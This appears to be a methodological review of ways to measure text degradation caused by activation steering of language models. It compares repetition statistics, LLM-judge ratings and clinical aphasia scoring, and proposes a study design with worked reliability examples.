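| Dimension | Cases restored |
|---|---|
| Evaluative language | 93% |
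| Terminology | 86% |
| Formality | 83% |
| Reasoning depth | 80% |
| Contextualization | 79% |
| Repetition | 48% |

In 93% of the successful cases, the model still preferred the same option as before, so most corrections did not undo the intended steering. Correcting one dimension had no consistent effect on related ones, which supports treating the dimensions as separate.

The 78% is a generous estimate, however, because the team tried seven to nine correction strengths on each answer and counted a success if any of them restored the score. They also used the best of three ways of applying the vector for each model and dimension. More attempts produce more successes, as in the search for damaged models that matched patients.

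Errors by the judge would add to the number of successes, because an answer wrongly scored 2 might score 0 on the next attempt whatever vector the team used. Applying random vectors at the same strengths would show how many successes come from repeated attempts and scoring errors.

Repetition was the hardest to correct, perhaps because there were too few repetitive unsteered answers to build a vector from. The team had to use steered answers instead, which mixed the repetition direction with the intended behaviour. The 48% also includes cases where the correction put back repetition that steering had removed. According to the published counts, the correction removed repetition introduced by steering in about 45% of cases, and in only 29% for Gemma.

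A person also read 484 answers from the successful corrections. About 74% had no obvious defect, but 16% were repetitive. A score for the corrected dimension alone would not have shown the repetition, which is a practical reason to record several properties at once.

### Perplexity and type-token ratio

Having a language model score every answer on 15 dimensions takes a lot of computation, so statistics that need less would be useful. Macocco and colleagues compared several such statistics with judged fluency. They generated text with the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models under six conditions: three steering methods, prompting, fine-tuning and no intervention. They then averaged each measure within each of the 48 combinations of model version and condition.

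Across the 48 averages, judged fluency had a rank correlation of 0 with perplexity and 0.81 with the type-token ratio, which falls when words repeat. Some of the texts that Macocco and colleagues print show why perplexity did not track fluency. The ratios in this table are calculated from those texts.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times | 4.3 | 0.17 |
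| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.2 | 0.58 |
| An ornate sentence about a rabbit dreaming of the sun | 17.5 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 | 0.86 |

The loop has the best perplexity of the four, and a grammatical question has the worst. The question scores badly because "carrot" is unexpected there and a short text gives little context for predicting it. Fine-tuned models also tended to write fluent, elaborate prose with high perplexity, so high perplexity can indicate either nonsense or originality.

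This comparison favoured the type-token ratio. The judge's instructions gave repetitive text as an example of a fluency score of 0 and excluded relevance and coherence with any wider context from the rating. A measure of repetition should correlate well with scores that penalise repetition but not drift.

As the recipes showed, the ratio detects the loop (0.22) but misses the drift (0.79). Macocco and colleagues also doubt it would be sensitive enough to pick up subtler damage from future steering methods.

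Steering success scores can be higher for looping text than for informative text. Macocco and colleagues measured how closely a text's embedding matched that of the target concept, "carrot". A looping text scored 0.60, while two informative sentences about carrots scored 0.54.

### Why correlations of averages say little about single texts

A statistic can closely track the average damage from a steering method and still miss much of the damage in individual texts. Suppose a researcher generates 100 texts at each of three steering strengths. Clean texts score 2 for fluency and broken ones score 0. Looping texts have a type-token ratio of 0.2, and all others, including garbled ones, have a ratio of 0.8.

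| Steering | Clean | Garbled | Looping | Average ratio | Average fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| Medium | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.68 | 1.2 |
| Strong | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0.56 | 0.6 |

The correlation between the averages is 1, but across the 300 individual texts it is only 0.61, and the ratio misses 60 of the 120 broken texts. The averages correlate because garbled text happens to become more common as loops do. If a different method caused garbling without loops, the ratio would not detect it.

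The zero correlation for perplexity also needs care, because fine-tuning can raise perplexity without harming fluency, which could hide a real relationship between the two within a single steering method. In Jeong's Llama model, for example, perplexity rose as the text became incoherent. Even if the 48 averages were independent, they would be too few to rule out a true correlation of up to about 0.28 in either direction.

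Steering barely introduced the target concept in the instruction-tuned models, and their fluency stayed close to its maximum. Most of the differences in fluency therefore probably came from the base models, which people don't usually use as assistants.

### False statements before loops

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, looked at damage that measures of repetition and fluency would miss. They steered 13 models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised chat messages, news articles or scientific papers. The steering targeted topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability.

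Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage in steered summaries. First, the model invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that were not in the article when they steered towards positive sentiment. At higher strengths, it repeated words associated with the steering direction. Invented facts were more common when they steered sentiment than when they steered ease of reading. The order of the stages is a useful observation, but it comes from reading the summaries. Braun and colleagues give no separate rates for the stages and did not measure the strength at which each begins.

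Steering began to damage text at different strengths depending on the attribute being steered. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scores against reference summaries were stable when sentiment was steered at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, but quality fell substantially when toxicity was steered at strengths above 1. Larger models could be steered more strongly before quality fell.

At moderate strengths, the most sensitive measure of text quality was Distinct-2, the number of different neighbouring word pairs divided by the total number of pairs. Passage A has 7 different pairs out of 26, or 0.27, and passage B has 22 out of 23, or 0.96. Common words such as "the" recur in any text, but exact pairs recur less often, so Distinct-2 penalises ordinary prose less than the type-token ratio does. Like that ratio, it does not detect drift, and an invented fact may not lower it.

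Clinical scoring could help with the first stage. A fluent, relevant but false statement can get full marks for coherence, whereas a CIU has to be accurate and main-concept scoring has a category for inaccurate statements. Summaries suit these methods because the scorer can check them against the original article, just as descriptions in a clinical task are checked against the picture. Braun and colleagues did not use clinical scoring, but their tasks would be a good place to try it.

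### Separate rates for loops, gibberish and drift

Some researchers report how often each kind of failure occurs. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used three methods to steer models towards values such as fairness and tradition.

| Steering method | Repetition | Gibberish | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength adjusted to each input | 17.3% | 0.7% | 131.1 |
| Main direction of difference between examples | 0.3% | 6.8% | 103.6 |
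| Difference of averages | 15.3% | 11.9% | 43.1 |

The first method mainly caused repetition, and the second mainly caused gibberish. A single quality score could rank the methods but would not show that they need different remedies. Zheng and colleagues also report that steering raised perplexity from 13.98 to 16.05, which they interpret as minimal degradation. That interpretation is hard to accept given the repetition rate for their default method, the first in the table.

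But they don't define either type of failure or give rates for unsteered text, so some of the repetition may have been there before steering. The three methods also used different steering strengths, so the table does not show that one type of vector inherently causes more loops than another.

*Genesis Steering* (2026) reports degenerate and off-topic answers separately at each strength. In one comparison of six vectors at strengths of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the highest rate of degenerate answers was 21%, at the strongest setting. The rate of off-topic answers never exceeded 1%. The published margins of error imply about 100 answers per setting, so only one answer out of roughly 2,400 was off-topic.

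In Wei and colleagues' storm installation, by contrast, drift was common even without steering. Much of the difference probably comes from the task, because a model continuing its own story for hundreds of steps has far more chances to drift than one answering a single question. Different judges and definitions may also contribute. Drift rates from one kind of task are not a sound basis for predicting rates in another.

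Wei and colleagues' judge also had a category that no aphasia test includes, for passages in which the model abandoned the story and responded like an AI assistant. In one, it refused to discuss self-harm and recommended a crisis hotline. This happened almost exclusively under steering, so it is better evidence of steering damage than drift is. On the Text Aphasia Battery, such passages would count only as off-topic, as would stories that wander to another planet.

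Wei and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to recognise each kind of failure from the model's activations. The classifiers scored 0.95 to 0.998 at separating failures from normal passages, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, two language models had agreed on all the training examples, so borderline passages would probably be harder to classify.

Repetition can also build up across a conversation while each reply looks fine on its own. Herbster and colleagues steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in conversations of five or ten turns. Alongside judged coherence, they measured the share of sentences whose embedding closely matched that of a sentence from an earlier turn, and the share of four-word sequences that had already appeared.

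In the five-turn test, which steered the model towards honesty, coherence stayed close to that of an unsteered honest model under all three steering methods, but repetition did not. Repetition was highest under the method that steered every token by the same amount and lowest under the one that corrected only tokens on the wrong side of a boundary, in proportion to the error. The coherence rating covers fluency, structure and grammar, so a well-written reply could repeat the previous one without losing marks.

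Uniform steering also lowered coherence in the ten-turn test, which steered towards compassion. Repetition rose in unsteered conversations too, since a longer history contains more to repeat. Herbster and colleagues include those baselines, which makes their figures easier to interpret than Zheng and colleagues' rates. Their results suggest that raters doing clinical scoring should read the whole conversation, because a single reply may not show perseveration.

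### The missing comparison

None of these experiments used an established clinical instrument, although at least two could be applied to steered text with little adaptation. Roll and colleagues designed the Text Aphasia Battery for written answers. Wang and colleagues selected the Western Aphasia Battery questions that work as text and rescaled the results to the original scoring range.

The existing steering studies can't fill the gap, even when combined. Adarsh and colleagues score many properties but compare them with perplexity, not with a judge's overall coherence rating. Macocco and colleagues check a judge's fluency score against human ratings but do not ask people to label separate faults. If agreement figures differed between the two studies, we could not tell whether the difference came from the instruments or from the texts and raters.

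A direct comparison would also need more text than most of these studies gave their human raters. The margin of error for kappa is approximately

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n] / (1 − c)

where p is observed agreement, c is chance agreement and n is the number of texts. Suppose the true kappa is 0.5 and each of two raters finds loops in a third of the texts. With 100 texts, the margin is about 0.18 either way, and with 500 it is about 0.08. For a fault that each rater finds in only 5% of texts, 500 texts still leave a margin of about 0.20. Researchers could reduce the number needed by deliberately including more examples of the rare faults, but the resulting kappa would then apply to that mixture and not to steered text in general.

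## Whether measures validated on patients remain valid for steered text

The rules for scoring patients' language mostly still apply to steered text. But evidence that the scores are stable, or that a low score means steering did damage, has to come from steered text, not from clinical research on patients.

Even with that evidence, a clinical tool would have to do better than a much cheaper alternative, which is to average more judge ratings.

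### From a text to a claim about damage

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, argued that researchers validate interpretations of scores, not tests. Kane's example is an algebra test that a college uses to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. This use assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right skills and that the cut-off is in the right place. It also assumes that the remedial course works, because if it doesn't, the placement system fails even if the test is good.

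The later form of Kane's approach divides the reasoning into four inferences, which *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* calls scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. The table applies them to steered text.

| Inference | What it assumes | Support from research on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from text to score | Scorers apply the rules correctly and consistently | Substantial, if the prompt fixes the subject |
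| Generalisation: from score to typical performance | New answers at the same steering strength would score about the same | Little |
| Extrapolation: from performance to a claim about damage | A lower score means worse text, and steering made it worse | Almost none |
| Implications: from the claim to a decision | Rejecting a steering strength because of the score is sensible | None |

The scoring rules transfer best to steered text because they refer to words and topics, not to the speaker's brain. A scorer can count correct information units (CIUs) in any text about a set subject. The figures for agreement between scorers transfer less well because they come mostly from partly intact speech.

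Validating a measure on steered text takes new evidence, because patients' scores and models' scores vary for different reasons. A patient's score changes between sessions because the patient is tired or remembers the test pictures, whereas a model's score changes because tokens are sampled at random. How much patients' scores vary therefore doesn't predict how much a model's scores will vary.

The weakest step in this approach is extrapolating from patients to steered models. Clinicians interpret a patient's score by comparing it with healthy speakers' scores, and they usually know that the patient has had a stroke. For a steered model, the right comparison is text from the same model without steering, and even a clear difference might be the change the researcher wanted rather than impairment.

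Kane advises testing the most doubtful assumption first, which here is extrapolation. Researchers tend to study reliability instead, partly because it has rigorous mathematics and needs no data beyond the test scores. Language-model research has similar gaps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% had evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

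*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts Kane's approach to machine learning. A researcher states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions it depends on, gathers evidence for and against them, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For example, the researcher might narrow "steering damages discourse" to "at α = 2, this model repeats itself more often when explaining how to cook".

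### Other human tests given to language models

Psychological questionnaires show that a human test can pass the early steps but fail at extrapolation. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality. Scores were fairly stable when the team reworded the questions, but less so when they reversed the order of the answers. The tests also correlated with each other roughly as theory predicts.

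But the scores did not match what the models did in practice. The team had the models write reference letters for men and women and recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users. Models with higher sexism and racism scores tended, if anything, to show less bias in these tasks.

Discourse measures are less exposed to this problem than questionnaires are. Researchers use a model's questionnaire answers about its attitudes to predict its behaviour elsewhere, whereas a CIU count describes text the model actually wrote. The short comprehension questions in the Text Aphasia Battery (TAB) are more exposed because they are closer to a questionnaire.

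Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, make a broader objection. They compare giving a human test to a model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Before comparing people and models, they require evidence of measurement invariance, which for damaged text would mean

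P(score | severity, patient) = P(score | severity, model)

If a patient's transcript and a model's answer are equally hard to follow, they should be equally likely to get any given score. The percentage of CIUs probably doesn't meet this condition. A model that loops until it reaches its word limit scores far lower than a patient who stops after three repeats, although a reader learns the same amount from both.

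This objection rules out saying that a steered model is "as impaired as" a patient with the same score. It matters less for comparing two steering strengths in one model, because the measure then has to work the same way at both strengths but doesn't have to work that way in patients.

### Separating damage from the intended change

Steering is supposed to change what a model writes, so successful steering may lower a relevance score. If a researcher steers a model towards the sea and asks for a pasta recipe, a CIU scorer will count most of the sea words as irrelevant. Main concept scores are less affected, because a recipe that includes every step gets full marks however often it mentions the sea.

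Two comparisons help separate damage from the intended change. One is with text the same model writes when prompted to mention the sea. The other is with text steered by a random vector of the same length as the sea vector. The random vector pushes the activations equally far but towards no particular subject. Suppose the results were as follows.

| Text | Percentage of CIUs (invented) |
|---|---|
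| Ordinary recipe | 80% |
| Prompted to mention the sea | 68% |
| Steered with a random vector | 72% |
| Steered towards the sea | 45% |

Steering lowered the score by 35 points, but mentioning the sea alone lowered it by 12. The other 23 points are a better estimate of the damage from steering. The random vector lowered the score by 8 points, so any perturbation of that size probably does some harm. The 8 and the 12 should not be added because they may overlap.

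Comparing steered text with prompted text is fair only if both express the concept about equally strongly. An automatic concept score is a poor way to match them, since Macocco and colleagues found that a repetitive loop about carrots scored higher than informative sentences about carrots. Prompted text can also be awkward, which would make the estimate of steering damage too low.

A model may be less sensitive to a random direction than to one it uses for a concept, so a harmless random vector doesn't prove that the loss under real steering was intended. Random vectors are more useful for checking claims about symptom profiles, because a profile that also appears under random vectors can't be specific to steering towards the sea. Similarly, Sühr and colleagues recall that researchers once took plausible-looking explanations of image classifiers as evidence that the explanation methods worked,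 until others produced similar explanations from networks with random weights.

### Prompts with a known target

Open-ended questions give a scorer no list of main concepts to check against, but three kinds of task do:

- **Procedures**, such as the TAB's cooking prompt with the meal named.
- **Retellings**, in which the prompt contains a short story and the model tells it again in its own words. The story stays in the model's context, so this does not test memory as the Cinderella task does, and scorers would have to penalise copying.
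- **Described scenes**, in which a written description replaces the picture that a patient would see.

These tasks are easier to score, but their results have to be extrapolated further. A steering strength that leaves recipes intact might still ruin advice about a missed deadline. Researchers could check this by running open-ended prompts alongside the fixed ones and applying measures that don't need a list, such as repetition counts and coherence ratings. If the steering methods rank the same on both kinds of prompt, the results from recipes probably apply more widely.

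One task of each kind is unlikely to be enough. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) cites earlier research on automatic scoring of schoolchildren's writing in which task and genre contributed substantially to the variation in scores. Struggling writers needed more tasks or ratings than other pupils for reliable scores. Badly steered text may well need more tasks or ratings too.

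### Clinical scoring by the same judge

A language model would often do the clinical scoring. If the same model also gives the overall rating, the two scores may agree because they share errors. The clinical score would then wrongly look like independent evidence.

Features that can be counted don't need a model to judge them. A short program can find repeated sentences, repeated word sequences and the point where a loop begins. Relevance and accuracy can't be counted, so if a model judges them, people need to score a sample of texts to check its judgements.

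Zhu (2026) reports such a check in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu constructed 180 short science answers in which each of ten checklist items was known to be present or absent, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them, a task similar to scoring main concepts. The model was wrong on 4.72% of items, and nearly all its errors were absent items marked as present. It accepted 10.4% of the absent items and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might remove many of them. Errors in a single rating from 0 to 100 could not be traced to particular lines in this way.

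Known error rates also allow a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-accept rate) / (1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate)

If a judge with Zhu's error rates found 60% of main concepts present in a set of recipes, the corrected figure would be 55%. But the correction works only if the error rates are right for those texts. If the judge marked 25% of absent concepts as present in heavily steered text, the true figure would be 47%. People therefore have to score samples from every steering strength, because a judge that becomes more lenient as text gets worse would lead to an underestimate of the damage.

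### Clinical labels as descriptions of text

Calling a model's output "anomic" suggests the model was searching for a word. Roll and colleagues try to prevent this reading of TAB scores. They describe the patterns in model output as "analogous, but not homologous" to human syndromes, do not assign models to types of aphasia, and warn against using the battery to diagnose people.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that claims about abstract abilities such as reasoning need a nomological network, a theory of how a trait relates to other traits and to observable behaviour. Freiesleben also argues that an account like Kane's gives too little guidance on what a test measures. Kane accepts that theoretical traits need such a network but distinguishes them from attributes that people can observe directly.

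Saying that a model has a word-finding impairment is a theoretical claim, unlike the observation that an answer repeats a sentence four times. The claim would need evidence that the model's naming errors, hesitations and comprehension are related as they are in patients. The lesioning experiments found that symptoms cluster differently in models, so that evidence is missing. Researchers can avoid the problem by using clinical labels only to describe text and choosing plain ones, such as "repeats itself" instead of "perseverates". Plain labels alone would not fix the experts' weak agreement on the TAB.

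### Averaging more judge ratings

The best argument against clinical tools is that researchers can make judge ratings more reliable by averaging several of them. The Spearman–Brown formula, used earlier to predict the reliability of a longer test, also works for averages. If one rating has a reliability of 0.6, the average of three has a reliability of (3 × 0.6) / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 0.82. Three calls to a language model cost much less than training someone to count CIUs.

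Averaging scores from several raters can make real ratings more reliable. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, analysed human ratings of 1,600 news summaries. For coherence, the reliability was 0.559 for one expert and, by the Spearman-Brown formula, 0.792 for the average of three.

Averaging ratings cancels out random errors but not errors that every rating shares. Suppose a judge's ratings have a variance of 10, with 4 from real differences in quality, 2 from a liking for tidy formatting, and 4 from random error. Suppose also that formatting is unrelated to quality. The formatting bias is the same each time the judge rates a given text, so it counts as reliable variance, and one rating has a reliability of (4 + 2) / 10, or 0.6.

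| Ratings averaged | Reliability | Share of variance due to quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.67 |

A third of the variance in the average rating will still come from formatting, however many ratings the researcher collects. Narayanan's data include a more extreme case, in which five crowd workers rated the same summaries as the experts. The crowd workers' average coherence rating had a reliability of 0.829, slightly better than the experts'. But the two groups' averages had a correlation of only 0.04, so the groups were consistently measuring different things.

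The formula also assumes that each new rating has independent errors, but the errors in repeated calls to one judge are not independent. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of 120 written requests. Three simulated judges scored each request five times under each of four wordings of the same rubric. Repeated runs of one judge with one wording agreed closely, with a typical alpha of 0.93. But when Kishore also counted differences between judges and wordings as error, the reliability of a single rating was 0.74.

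Five runs raised reliability to 0.78, below the 0.93 that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. By Kishore's figures, even unlimited runs would not raise it above 0.80. Four ratings spread over two judges and two wordings reached 0.88, so varying the judge and the wording is much more effective than adding runs.

A panel of different judges still shares errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and measured the average correlation between their errors. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

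effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation)

With a correlation of 0.391, the panel of nine judges was worth 2.18 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges choosing between pairs of answers were worth 3.51, and shared errors remained across different model families and prompt styles. Neither task involved rating fluency, so the exact numbers may not apply to fluency ratings. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) accordingly treats the Spearman–Brown figure for its own panel of five judges as an upper bound.

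Clinical scorers can share biases too, so this problem alone doesn't show that clinical tools are better. The loss of detail is a clearer difference. If judges give both the looping recipe and the drifting one an average of 10 out of 100, a hundred more ratings will make those averages more precise but won't distinguish looping from drifting.

A fairer comparison would use a judge that answers separate questions about repetition, relevance and accuracy. This would restore much of the detail without any clinical training. The case for the clinical tools would then depend on whether their tested definitions and scoring rules work better than questions a steering researcher could write in an afternoon.

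### The design of a direct comparison

A direct comparison would score the same texts with every tool. The following design is small enough for people to read everything.

| Kind of text | Combinations | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Steered towards a concept | 6 concepts × 8 prompts × 4 strengths × 2 seeds | 384 |
| Steered with a random vector | 3 vectors × 8 prompts × 4 strengths × 2 seeds | 192 |
| Prompted to express the concept | 6 concepts × 8 prompts × 2 seeds | 96 |
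| Neither steered nor prompted | 8 prompts × 2 seeds | 16 |

A seed is the number that determines a model's random choices, so two seeds give two different answers under the same conditions. Every concept appears with every prompt, strength and seed. Otherwise, if a difficult prompt appeared mostly at high strengths, its effect on the text would look like steering damage. The eight prompts should all ask for procedures, retellings or descriptions of scenes. If each answer has about 50 words, eight answers provide the 300 to 400 words that Brookshire and Nicholas recommended for a stable CIU score.

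Several language models would rate all 688 texts for coherence, each using more than one wording of the rubric. Trained scorers would apply the clinical measures, and three speech-language pathologists would independently record the faults they saw and the severity of each. Nobody scoring should know how a text was produced. At five minutes a text, each pathologist would need about 57 hours.

Generalizability theory, the method behind Kishore's figures, can then divide the variation in each tool's scores among its sources. Call each combination of a concept and a strength a setting. With n prompts, one seed per prompt and k scorers, the reliability of a setting's average score is

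G = S / (S + P/n + D/n + R/k + E/(n × k))

S is the variance between settings, which the researcher wants to measure. P is the variance from settings affecting some prompts more than others, D is the variance from the seed, and R is the variance from scorers disagreeing about which settings are worse. E is the remaining variance. With two seeds, the researcher can estimate P and D separately.

Suppose S is 4, P is 2, D is 3, R is 1 and E is 2.

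| Prompts | Scorers | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.82 |

In this example, a researcher learns much more from one scorer reading ten answers than from ten scorers reading one answer. Averaging judge ratings or clinical scores of a single text cannot correct for an unlucky prompt or seed, so researchers should compare the two tools on equal numbers of answers and, ideally, at equal cost.

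The analysis also keeps simple programs from gaining an unfair advantage. A script that computes the type-token ratio gives the same text the same score every time, so its R is zero, but its scores still vary with the prompt and the seed. Human scorers and judges also need a consistent rule. Kishore's three judges reach 0.93 with four wordings if they stand for any capable judge, and 0.98 if the conclusion applies only to those three. Comparing tools is meaningless if one is given the higher kind of figure and another the lower.

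G depends on how different the settings are, just as the intraclass correlation depends on the spread of a sample. Zhu showed a similar effect with a coefficient for the consistency of checklist items, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied, even with the judge's error rate held constant. Researchers should therefore report the variances as well as G, and calculate them separately for mild and severe steering.

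### Results that would decide between the tools

Retest stability is the easiest result to obtain. The researcher scores each setting on text from one set of seeds, scores it again on text from the other, and compares each tool's smallest detectable change with the range of scores it produces. If a clinical measure were less stable than an average of judge ratings that takes the same resources, that would contradict the claim that the clinical measure is "more reliable".

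A useful tool must also respond to small increases in steering strength, where researchers set their limits. One way to compare tools with different scales is

sensitivity = average change in score / standard deviation of that change across seeds

Suppose that raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the judge's average score from 90 to 88 (standard deviation 5) and the average number of main concepts from 3.8 to 3.5 (standard deviation 0.5). Dividing each fall by its standard deviation gives sensitivities of 0.4 and 0.6, so the main-concept score detects the change better. This is an advantage only if prompted text that expresses the steered concept equally strongly does not show the same fall in main concepts.

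Testing the "finer-grained" claim requires pairs of texts that a judge rates equally, where one repeats itself and the other drifts off topic. Ordinary readers should label the texts, because using the clinical scorers' own labels would make the test circular. A clinical profile should tell the two apart far more often than chance. It should also outperform simpler alternatives, such as the type-token ratio, which already detects most repetition, and a judge that answers separate questions about repetition and relevance. If these alternatives work equally well, researchers need a more detailed score, but it doesn't have to be clinical.

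The hardest test is whether clinical scores predict what readers understand. People could read each recipe and write down the steps, or read a retelling and answer questions about the story. The researcher would fit one model to predict their results from the averaged judge ratings alone and another that adds the clinical scores, then test both on concepts not used in the fitting. A reader could learn two of the four steps from the looping recipe, but perhaps only the first from the drifting one. If clinical scores predict such differences between texts that judges rate equally, they measure a loss that the judge rating misses. If they don't, they may still help an engineer find out what went wrong, but they would not be a better measure of how much steering harmed the text.
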